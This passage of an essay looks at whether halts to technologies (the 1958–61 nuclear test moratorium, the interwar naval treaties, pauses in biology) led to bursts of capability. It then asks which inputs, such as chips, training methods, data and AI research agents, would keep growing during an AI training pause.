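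On 8 August, with the National Security Council about to hear the report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested that the president ask about "the prospects of better intelligence" (*Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy*). Bundy also asked Seaborg that day for a standby plan for American tests (State Department, *List of Documents*). Khrushchev was meanwhile boasting about a 100-megaton bomb. The American negotiator Arthur Dean recalled these boasts in a statement of 1 September (The American Presidency Project), after the Soviet Union had announced its tests.

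The government did learn of the announcement in advance. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on 30 August says that word came through intelligence channels and that officials began drafting a reply before the broadcast at 7 p.m. Washington time. The White House released its statement at about 9 p.m. The telephone calls cited in the note all took place that evening, so the warning probably came only hours ahead, which was too little time to prepare a test.

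### What came out afterwards

The September estimate came a week after the first explosion and placed the Soviet decision to resume testing in late July. It correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would soon explode a very large bomb, perhaps larger than any it had tested before.

Herbert Scoville of the CIA, who had served on both the 1958 working group and Fisk's panel, gave a fuller account. On 22 November 1961, less than three weeks after the Soviet series ended, he briefed the Committee of Principals, a group of senior officials who dealt with disarmament. Seaborg asked how long the Soviet Union had been preparing. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Goodby, 1961) records Scoville's answer that it had probably been working on the logistics since the spring of 1961, and that the heavy build-up in the north, where it had its Arctic test site, probably began only in July. He added that design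 work had obviously gone on vigorously since 1958.

The dates of the activities can be set against the dates on which they appear in these papers.

| Soviet activity | When it took place | Earliest of these papers to mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Design work | From 1958 | 2 March 1961 |
| Stalling in Geneva | By spring 1961 | 21 April 1961 |
| Test-site preparations | Probably from spring 1961 | 7 September 1961 |
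| Decision to test | Probably late July 1961 | 7 September 1961 |
| Heavy build-up in the north | Probably from July 1961 | 22 November 1961 |

Before the announcement, officials in Washington knew that Soviet designers were busy, that they had technical reasons to test, and that Soviet diplomats were in no hurry to reach a treaty. None of these papers shows anyone warning Kennedy before 30 August that a test series was imminent, but the agencies may still have seen activity at the sites. They wrote of "many months" of preparation only eight days after the announcement, so they may already have had reports that they took for ordinary readiness, or they may have gone back to old reports and seen new meaning in them. Censors have also removed much of what Fisk and his colleagues wrote about intelligence sources.

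Better intelligence in the spring would have had limited value. If the September estimate was right, the preparations were a hedge until late July, so spies could not have reported a decision to test before then because Khrushchev had not made one. The build-up in the north was a stronger sign, but it left at most two months to notice it, understand it and act. Scoville's account also implies a shorter preparation than the year or more described in press reports at the time, unless those reports counted design work.

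A letter from Seaborg to Kennedy on 29 November, published after Goodby's minutes, shows how much design work can go on out of sight. Seaborg wrote that during the moratorium the American laboratories had exploited the results of their 1958 Pacific tests "about as far as it is feasible to go" without new tests. The laboratories and the Defense Department proposed 49 shots for an atmospheric series planned for 1962, and the review recommended at least 27. Some of these shots were meant to measure the effects of explosions, so not all 49 would have tested new designs. Even so, many designs were waiting to be tested, and a foreign government would have struggled to find this out.

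Scoville told the committee that the Soviet Union had tested everything it had and would need at least six to nine months before it could test anything else. Its next large series began in August 1962, about nine months after the first ended. According to Seaborg's letter, the normal cycle of designing, testing and redesigning took about a year. This evidence suggests that the halt created a backlog that the Soviet Union cleared in one series of tests, after which its designers returned to roughly their usual pace.

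### Could a treaty forbid preparations?

The Committee of Principals also had to consider whether the United States should still sign the test ban treaty it had proposed in April. Seaborg said he would be willing to freeze weapons technology where it stood in both countries. He worried most that a treaty would not prevent the Soviet Union from preparing another series for several years and then resuming tests. Bundy asked whether the negotiators could add anything to the treaty to stop this, and those present thought they could not.

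Goodby does not record why, but a clause against preparations would have been difficult to enforce, because it would have meant distinguishing a cable for a bomb test from a cable for something else, and a calculation for a new warhead from one for the upkeep of an old one. Harlan Cleveland of the State Department observed that a need to inspect preparations might push the United States towards combining the test talks with those on general disarmament. Presumably he meant that inspectors would need access to so many laboratories and bases that only a much broader agreement could provide it.

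Charles Stelle, a diplomat from the Geneva delegation, suggested a simpler answer, that the United States also prepare to resume testing. Seaborg did not think this was feasible. Bundy agreed that the country would find it difficult to prepare for something it had promised in a treaty not to do.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, doubted that the problem was as serious as it looked. He thought the key issue was whether the United States lacked anything it needed for its security, not whether it equalled the Soviet Union in every branch of weapons technology. By that standard, a surprise test series is dangerous only if its results would change the military balance before the other side could respond. This seems the better way to judge the risk, though Seaborg could reply that nobody knows beforehand what a series will reveal. In his letter a week later, Seaborg warned that the Soviet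 advances, especially if followed by more tests, might bring "drastic, and possibly decisive" changes.

The officials did agree in opposing another informal halt. Seaborg had written to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in October to oppose another uncontrolled moratorium, and Rusk told the November meeting that the United States would not accept an unpoliced one during the talks. Kennedy took the same position publicly on 2 March 1962, in an address that complained of the secret Soviet preparations. The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech* summarised him as saying that he would not risk another moratorium without inspection. He also thought it unrealistic to expect scientists to keep preparing tests that might never take place, which in effect answered Stelle.

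The inspection Kennedy later demanded was mainly a check for secret tests. On 29 March, Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, called for an international organisation to run seismic stations and make a limited number of visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. These visits might have exposed a secret underground explosion, but they would not have warned of an open test series like the one in 1961, because inspectors would have set out only after a tremor.

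Kennedy guarded against secret preparations by keeping the United States ready to test. By 1 November 1961 the National Security Council had a draft presidential statement promising that "all necessary advance preparations" would be complete whenever the country needed to test (Smith, in *Memorandum from Smith to National Security Council*). In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada to help the treaty talks, but he said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) that the United States was keeping its "capability and readiness" to resume at any time and would not accept another indefinite moratorium.

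### Safeguard C

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 did not restrict preparations. It banned all tests except those underground, which were the hardest to detect. Each side could largely monitor the banned tests with its own instruments. The American military chiefs' demand for continued readiness became Safeguard C, which in Ogle's words required "readiness to test in the prohibited environments". The United States thus did what Bundy had thought difficult. This was easier because the policy was public and underground tests kept the weapons laboratories at work.

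The AEC set up a readiness programme. It fitted out three large jets as flying laboratories, and crews rehearsed test operations in the Pacific, where the government kept a base available on Johnston Island. Scientists also used the jets to observe solar eclipses, which gave them practice at getting instruments to an exact place at an exact time. The programme's leader, Robert Brownlee, suggested the history that Ogle wrote, so that planners facing another sudden resumption could learn from the last one.

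This readiness did not last. By 1985, according to John Foster's foreword to Ogle's book, underground testing sustained "only a small fraction" of the capability that atmospheric tests would require. As a former laboratory director, Foster had reason to want more money for readiness, but his account fits what Kennedy said in 1962 about the difficulty of keeping scientists on standby.

The United States also improved its monitoring after 1963, though again mostly to detect explosions. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a secret agreement of 1964–65 under which the Air Force supplied equipment for British-run stations in places including Fiji, Mauritius and South Africa. Later, satellites made test sites easier to watch. By the 1990s, according to the National Security Archive, American intelligence was following activity at China's Lop Nur site with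 overhead photography, intercepted signals and human sources. Overhead photographs can show new roads and drilling rigs, but not design work done on computers.

### When both sides stay ready

The case for mutual readiness is that it leaves each side less to gain from a surprise resumption. After September 1961 the United States took almost eight months to begin testing in the Pacific. If it had been able to start in three, the Soviet Union would have had a much shorter lead, and perhaps less reason to break the halt. Readiness also reduces the damage from an intelligence failure, since a country that can respond quickly depends less on warning.

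But readiness also makes it easier to resume testing. Breakout is a party's rapid move, open or secret, from permitted activity to the forbidden capability, and breakout time is how long that move would take from the position the rules allow. Readiness shortens breakout time for every party that has it, and it makes preparations harder to interpret. The build-up in the north was the clearest physical sign in 1961 that testing was about to resume, and a country that kept ships, crews and instruments permanently in place would need little build-up. If both countries kept their test sites fully staffed, each would have less warning of the other's decision to resume and more reason to suspect one.

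Readiness is also easier for some governments to maintain than for others. Foster thought the Soviet Union could prepare elaborate tests in secret while the United States was "severely self-constrained". Mutual readiness could therefore become one-sided within a few years, even if both countries kept to the agreement.

A country needs ships and crews to resume testing quickly, but the number of useful tests it can run depends on how many untested designs it has. Safeguard C covered the ships and crews, and underground testing kept the number of untested designs down. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union returned to atmospheric testing after 1963. Safeguard C may have contributed to that, but the treaty's record is weak evidence that it did, because designers who could test underground had much less to gain from breaking the ban than designers did in 1961.

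## What happened when other technologies were halted

The test moratorium of 1958–61 is only one case, and the Berlin crisis makes it hard to interpret. If halts generally build up capability, the same should have happened with other technologies when work on them stopped and later resumed.

### A search through several hundred graphs

Jeffrey Heninger made the widest search for such cases in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looking through two collections of data for a pause followed by a recovery. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and the quantity produced. AI Impacts' investigation of sudden leaps in technology has 21 case studies, most of which track record performances. Heninger also considered bans that governments had later lifted completely.

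The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little from then until 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to more urgent work, but during the war engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, which rose quickly for two years. The case meets both of Heninger's criteria because an outside event caused the pause and a better input drove the recovery. But the record never quite returned to its old trend line, and it soon stalled again.

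The war explains only part of this pause, because it ended in 1945 and the pause lasted another eighteen years. During that time, only the lack of a suitable engine and of money kept anyone from building a faster car. Heninger notes that few people cared enough about the record to spend much on it. If the record had been more important, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner and made progress smoother.

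Optical cables more closely fit the expected pattern of a pause followed by faster progress, but no one imposed the pause. It happened because the fourth generation of cables needed three design changes to work at the same time, while most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth without an imposed halt, as physicists reached the limits of one design and moved to the next.

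Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, seems a more promising example of capability building up during a ban. Industrial methods improved greatly during the ban, and foreign producers kept working, so American alcohol might have suddenly become cheaper when it ended. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest a sharp fall in cost, but the ban ended during the Great Depression, when many people had little to spend.

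Heninger concluded that overhang is at least uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. The several hundred graphs make this evidence look stronger than it is. Its strength depends on how many of the technologies had a pause with an outside cause, and Heninger does not give that number. If only a few did, we can infer little about how rare overhang is from one partial example among them.

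### Does AI have a different bottleneck?

Heninger offers several explanations for the lack of examples, but calls them speculative. One is that temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer. Heninger cites research on closely decided referendums in American states, which found that about 40 per cent of the policies were still in force a century later. Another is that a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, students and skilled staff, and they may not return when it ends.

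Heninger also points to nuclear power, which became steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates think looser rules could make it about ten times cheaper. If looser rules would return costs to the old trend, they should expect it to become about a million times cheaper. The comparison illustrates the problem with simple extrapolation, but it is weak evidence about overhang because Heninger fitted the trend to only four years of data and admits that it might well have levelled off anyway.

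One reader of the AI Impacts blog, where the study appeared, objected that many technologies have no overhang because they advance only through research on the technology itself, and a pause stops that research. AI may instead depend mainly on compute, which the reader expected to keep getting cheaper even if developers paused.

The land speed record supports this objection. It is the one case where Heninger found a jump, and its main input, the jet engine, came from another industry that kept improving it while car builders made no record attempts. But racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the lack of attempts did not slow engine development. AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. If a pause cut their orders, chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve their products. Orders would fall less if the pause banned only training,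 since companies would still buy chips to serve customers.

### The battleship holiday

After the study appeared, a reader suggested a case Heninger had not examined, the naval treaties between the world wars. These treaties resemble an AI pause more closely than the land speed record does, because rival governments agreed to stop building a weapon they all thought important.

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference of 1921 by offering to scrap 30 warships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan also made large cuts. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the American offer came to 846,000 tons, and the United States eventually gave up 771,000. The treaty of February 1922 limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage, Japan 60 per cent of that, and France and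 Italy 35 per cent each, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991). The same ratio applied to aircraft carriers. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, no carrier 27,000 and no cruiser 10,000. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended this building holiday to the end of 1936. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, still allowed France and Italy to build some replacements they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. Countries largely complied with the holiday. According to Hansard (1939), the record of the British Parliament, the United States completed seven capital ships between 1918 and 1935, Britain and Japan three each, Germany two, and other countries none. Shipyards had begun most of these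 ships before the 1922 treaty.

Meanwhile, the navies put their effort into other ships. The first treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to the U.S. Navy's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Engvig writes in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* that the treaty led to more development of cruisers and submarines, and also of carriers, which it did limit. The London treaty then capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan.

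The treaty also let the United States turn two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the American fleet in the Second World War, thought this was lucky. He wrote in *Our Navy at War* (King, 1944) that the ships would have been nearly obsolete by 1944 as battlecruisers but were effective as carriers. No treaty limited naval aircraft, and the American navy developed dive bombing and carrier tactics between the wars.

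### Tonnage before and after

The first four columns below show figures that ministers gave Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Naval Armaments*. The last column comes from Time's *NAVY*, except for the American figure. That figure is calculated from a later Time report, which put the 1943 fleet at 2,217,982 tons, 70 per cent more than in 1940.

| Navy | August 1914 | November 1918 | January 1930 | Treaty maximum, end of 1936 | Around 1940 |
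|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Commonwealth | 2,160,000 | 2,566,000 | 1,253,000 | 1,151,000 | 1,254,000 |
| United States | 881,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,204,000 | 1,139,000 | 1,305,000 |
| Japan | 522,000 | 661,000 | 807,000 | 714,000 | 961,000 |
| France | 746,000 | 670,000 | 496,000 | not set | not given |
| Italy | 354,000 | 380,000 | 311,000 | not set | not given |

The treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan refused to renew them. About three years later, the British fleet was the same size as in 1930, the American fleet was about 8 per cent larger, and the Japanese fleet was about 19 per cent larger. The number of finished ships did not jump, partly because a battleship took about three years to build.

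Construction rose much faster. In July 1937, Britain had some 570,000 tons of warships under construction, nearly half the tonnage of its entire fleet in 1930 (Hansard 1937). The United States had about 347,000 tons under construction or on order. By July 1939, the British total was 712,000 tons (summed from figures in Hansard's *Ship Construction*), about 40 per cent more than in July 1914, at the height of the earlier arms race.

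The largest increase came later, in the United States. In July 1940 Congress authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships, slightly more than the entire existing fleet. The *Annual Report of the Secretary of the Navy* (1941) says the number of private shipyards building for the navy rose from 12 to 108 within a year. The United States had seven first-line carriers and one small escort carrier when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. King reports that it had put more than 50 carriers of all types into service by the end of 1943.

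Heninger later examined tonnage figures for many navies between 1865 and 2011. The American navy appeared to show an overhang, and perhaps the Italian navy did too, but those of the other great powers did not. Heninger then judged the figures unreliable, because they mixed warships with auxiliaries and ships in service with ships in reserve, and seemed in places to be wrong by a factor of ten. Other figures from the period also disagree. American naval intelligence credited Britain with 2,133,000 tons in November 1938, according to the United Press Association's *Democracies’ Great Tonnage*. That is 70 per cent more than the figure Time gave soon afterwards, presumably because only one of the counts included ships under construction or auxiliaries.

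### How much the war explains

The timing suggests that war, not the end of the treaties, drove most of the American expansion. Congress passed its great naval bill three and a half years after the treaties lapsed, but only about a month after the fall of France, when the United States faced the possible loss of the British fleet. The United States had also kept its navy well below the treaty limits for years, though this is not apparent from the 1930 total, which includes many ageing destroyers from the First World War. The limits therefore cannot have been holding back much growth.

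Britain adopted its first rearmament programme around the beginning of 1936, while the naval treaties were still in force. The programme enlarged the army and air force, which no treaty had limited, as well as the navy. If the end of the treaties had been the main cause of rearmament, the navy should have grown while the other services did not.

Battleships are the best evidence of a backlog. The London treaty had postponed the replacement of old ships, so when it ended, navies needed to replace many at about the same time. The United States had ten battleships under construction in 1940, after completing none since the early 1920s. Without the building holiday, it would probably have spread these replacements over more years, though it might not have built fewer ships in total.

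Some design work began before the limits ended. American designers started on the *North Carolina* class in 1935, anticipating the replacement ships that the treaties would allow. Naval Gazing's *Lion and Vanguard* notes that British designers had already studied ships with larger guns when Japan's refusal to sign a new treaty raised the limit from 14 to 16 inches. But King also names a type of large cruiser whose design studies began only after the limits ended.

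Aircraft carriers are weaker evidence for overhang than they seem. American carrier strength grew several times over in two years, after aircraft had improved for twenty. But the treaties had let navies build carriers within generous limits, so navies did not have to wait for the treaties to end to take advantage of better aircraft. Without a war against Japan, the United States would have had little reason to build dozens of carriers in 1942 and 1943, whether or not there had been treaties.

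The holiday also destroyed some of the capacity needed to recover. King wrote that when a country builds no ships of a given type for a long time, its designers face "handicaps taking years to overcome", because they can't learn by trial and error. According to *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval arms makers, shortages of skilled workers and plant were delaying British rearmament by 1937, and large guns and armour plate were among the worst bottlenecks. Battleships need both, so the holiday probably caused part of the shortage. The government had also caused some of it by assuming every year until 1932 that no major war would come within ten years. The lost skills slowed the recovery but evidently did not prevent it. Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, calls the idea of British naval decline a myth, and the tonnage under construction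 in 1939 supports that view.

The Washington treaty had stopped the United States from fortifying the Pacific island of Guam. King recalls that even after the country was free to resume the work, Congress debated a proposal to do so and rejected it.

### Nuclear testing since 1992

The present halt to nuclear testing has lasted more than ten times as long as the one that ended in 1961. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), a 1992 law barred American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested first. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since, so the halt now rests on presidential policy. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996, but it has never come into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

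The United States has put far more effort into replacing nuclear tests than it did in 1958. Under a programme that began in 1993, laboratories use supercomputers and non-nuclear experiments to check whether old warheads still work. By August 2025 they had also conducted 34 subcritical experiments, which use fissile material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Officials want to conduct three a year by the end of the decade. For 2026 they requested $4.2 billion for the research budget that includes much of this work, $1.1 billion more than the year before.

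The United States has become less able to carry out a full nuclear test. In 1961 it began underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed. Official policy now allows 36 months to prepare even a test of an existing weapon with limited instruments. Since 2010 the government has had no separate budget for test readiness and has relied on other programmes to keep the necessary people in practice, as the rocket and Plowshare projects did in Nevada around 1960.

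How long a test would take depends on its purpose. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41* gives 24 to 36 months for a full underground test and six to ten months for a simple one. A source told CNN that getting scientifically useful data would take at least 36 months, but that officials could "make the ground shake" sooner if they only wanted to send a political signal. A 2012 National Academies study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that environmental and safety rules accounted for more of the delay than lost equipment. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, so the official figure probably overstates how long a test would take in a crisis.

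At the end of October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries (American Institute of Physics). The Arms Control Association replied that contained underground tests were at least 36 months away (*ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks*). Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" but checks on the other parts of a weapon (*Energy Secretary Says No Nuclear Explosions 'For Now'*). The laboratories had been doing such work for decades.

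The halt was still in place in September 2026, when *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026) described it as a voluntary moratorium that the largest nuclear powers kept but that American policy had put in doubt. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. It said the aim was to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) writes in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion imitated a nuclear test in a cavity that muffles the shock, a method that China allegedly uses in secret. Researchers had done similar experiments in salt cavities in 1959 and 1960.

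Because the major powers have not openly resumed testing, this case cannot show whether their capabilities would jump if they did. It does suggest that some would gain more than others. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests by its own count. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, gives 715 for the Soviet Union and Russia and 45 for China. American designers can check their simulations against far more data than Chinese designers can, so they would learn less from another test. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed, and to use their tests to catch up. A halt can therefore protect the leader's advantage, and the countries behind the leader may have the most to gain when the halt ends.

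Better simulation could also create a backlog of untested warhead designs for the laboratories to try if the halt ended. Some analysts worry that new American designs will lead to demands for tests. Some of the designs would probably fail, as untested designs from the earlier moratorium did.

### Two pauses in biology

In 1974, soon after scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking researchers to halt certain kinds of these experiments. Heninger describes the halt as a ban on all of them, which is broader than what the letter requested. The request had no legal force, but scientists complied. At a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, they replaced the halt with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required precautions for others. The National Institutes of Health, the main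 American funder of medical research, made compliance a condition of its grants. Officials have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

Genetic engineering advanced rapidly after the halt, and by 1978 researchers had made bacteria that produced human insulin. This is weak evidence for or against overhang. The field was too new to have an earlier trend to return to, and a halt of about seven months left little time for unused capability to build up. A powerful new method would also be expected to bring rapid growth without a halt.

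The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such experiments if they might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 but required a special review of each proposal. By early 2019 reviewers had approved two projects, both continuing earlier work on bird flu. That looks more like a slow restart than a release of stored-up work, but the field is so small and the review so strict that researchers could have had a backlog of ideas that never became experiments.

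### Which halts led to a rush

The table sets these cases beside the earlier test moratorium.

| Halt | How it ended | What improved meanwhile | Urgency at the end | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record, from 1939 | The war ended | Jet engines | Low | A burst from 1963, short of the old trend |
| Capital ships, 1922–36 | The treaties lapsed | Aircraft, ship designs | High | Heavy building, with shortages of skills and plant |
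| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | One side resumed | Calculations, weapon designs | High | A Soviet rush and a slower American recovery |
| Nuclear tests, since 1992 | Still in force | Computers, experiments | Disputed | Not yet known |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Guidelines replaced it | Little time for change | Moderate | Rapid growth in a new field |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Case-by-case review replaced it | Laboratory methods | Low | A few approved projects |

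Six cases are too few for statistics, and people picked them because the halts were memorable. Pauses that ended quietly attract less attention, so this list probably contains too many dramatic endings. Every judgement about catch-up also depends on a guess about how many battleships or bombs the powers would have built without a halt.

Still, some differences between the cases plausibly help explain why work resumed faster after some halts than others. The large rushes came where the restriction disappeared completely and a government urgently wanted the result. Where new rules replaced the halt, as in biology, they limited how fast work could resume. An input that improves independently of the halted technology can make a jump possible, but years may pass before anyone pays to use it, as happened with the jet engine. Lost skills and equipment slow the recovery, as they did in British gun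 factories and at the American test sites in the Pacific.

These conditions are hard to separate because urgent demand often ends a halt. Japan left the naval treaties because it wanted a larger fleet, and the Soviet Union resumed testing during a confrontation over Berlin. In both cases, rivalry might have produced a burst of activity even if nothing had built up beforehand. The same difficulty would arise if an AI pause collapsed because one country feared another was about to overtake it, since that fear would also push developers to use every chip and method they had.

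## What would keep growing during an AI training pause

Five inputs largely determine how much more capable developers could quickly make AI when a pause ended: the stock of chips, the computing power chips provide per dollar, the methods for training models, the data to train them on, and the research that existing AI systems can do. The narrowest kind of pause bans only large training runs. A broader one also bans research aimed at making AI more capable, and the broadest stops the production of AI chips as well. The table shows which inputs would keep growing under each kind if everyone obeyed the rules.

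| Input | Large training runs banned | Capability research banned too | Chip production stopped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips | Grows | Grows, perhaps more slowly | Levels off once companies install the last chips made |
| Chip efficiency | Improves | Improves | Improves only on paper |
| Training methods | Improve | Improve only as a by-product of permitted work | Improve only as a by-product of permitted work |
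| Stored data | Grows | Grows through ordinary use | Grows through ordinary use, within the limits of existing chips |
| Research by AI agents | Continues with existing models | Stops | Stops |

### Chips

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million, and its *AI chip production* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will gradually fall towards 2.5 times a year. Demand still looks strong, however. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies AI chips designed by Google, shipped twice as much computing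 power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

Better chips explain only a small part of this growth, and the rest comes from companies spending more. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reports that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which matches the doubling time of two and a half years in Belrose's argument.

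A ban on training or on AI research would not restrict either kind of growth. If chip production stopped, the number of installed chips would level off once companies had installed those already made. Engineers could still design better chips, but no one could make them until production resumed, much as the warhead designs of 1961 could not be tested until the moratorium ended.

### How fast methods improve

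Estimates of how fast training methods improve vary far more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, which means that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls each year to between a third and a sixtieth of the previous year's amount.

The two ends of the range measure different things. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023 by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. The higher one comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, which estimated how much less compute later developers needed to match an existing model. (Scher's "catch-up" means rivals drawing level with a leader, not recovery after a halt.) For each of a dozen scores on a benchmark index, Scher drew a line through the models that had, when they appeared, reached that score with the least compute so far.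 A weighted average of the lines gave about 57 times a year, and the median gave 16. Single lines ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, a spread that reflects how few models some of them rest on. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between 2 and 200.

Imitators have an advantage that leaders lack, because they can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) cites an early case in which a small model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't by itself take anyone past the strongest existing model. The highest rates are therefore much more relevant to whether a pause could keep others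 from reaching existing capabilities than to how far the leaders would jump when it ended.

Estimates meant to cover the whole field are lower but still vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 3 to 4 times, one of them a guess by Amodei. Ho's best guess is now about 10 times, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it includes the later stages of training, in which developers now teach models to reason through problems at length.

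Poor data widens the range further. Companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, and they can tune their models to popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Ho concedes that this is false and that, by one critic's calculation, the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

The remaining reason for the spread matters most for a pause, because it concerns what happens when training runs stop growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements. Together these improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use. This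 gain grew with the size of the run. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the team attributed 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scale. On this account, methods became about 2.1 times as efficient each year, and much of the improvement came from applying a few good ideas to ever larger runs. The extrapolation is bold, since the largest model in the experiments had about 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a leading system has. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives an even lower figure of 1.6 times a year when the amount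 of data and model size are fixed.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a ban on large runs would slow the measured improvement in methods even if researchers carried on as before. It could also create an algorithmic overhang, because a method that helps only at large scale would go unused until the ban ended. But researchers would struggle to identify such methods from small experiments, which can understate or overstate a method's value at large scale. After a pause, developers would have a long list of promising methods and would not know which ones worked at large scale.

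A ban on capability research would stop most of this if people obeyed it. Some progress would still come from permitted work, because companies would want to serve existing models more cheaply. One of the innovations Barnett lists behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, is doing the model's calculations with less precise numbers. Engineers look for savings like that whether or not they plan to train a model.

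### Data and AI agents

There is no reliable estimate of how fast stored data grows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found hardly any estimates even of what AI companies spend on data. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice tasks that a model can learn from by trial and error. A training ban would not interrupt this work, and companies could commission tasks for models they were not yet allowed to train. A research ban might cover such tasks, but customers would keep using existing models, and companies could later train on the records of that use.

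Ho suspects that much of what researchers have measured as progress in methods came from better data. Adding a separate growth rate for data would therefore count some of the same progress twice.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have only recently become a research input. Cunningham and colleagues list several signs of their contribution. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff reported a factor of about 4, which the economists think is very likely too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* offers a less subjective measure from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of working days on which contributors added code that had taken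 very high effort rose from about 2 to about 8 per cent.

Under a training ban, AI agents would keep working, and companies could run more of them as they acquired more chips. But the ban would weaken the feedback loop in which better agents help build still better ones. Without a pause, that loop could lead to a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips.

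Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration, using an index on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. A productivity gain in research of at least 15 per cent for each extra point would be enough. Even if Anthropic's factor of 4 were correct, the gain since early 2025 would be only about 9 per cent a point, though the economists expect that figure to rise. During a pause, agents would still speed up the search for methods, but the speed-up would compound much less because the agents could improve only as far as smaller, permitted training runs allowed.

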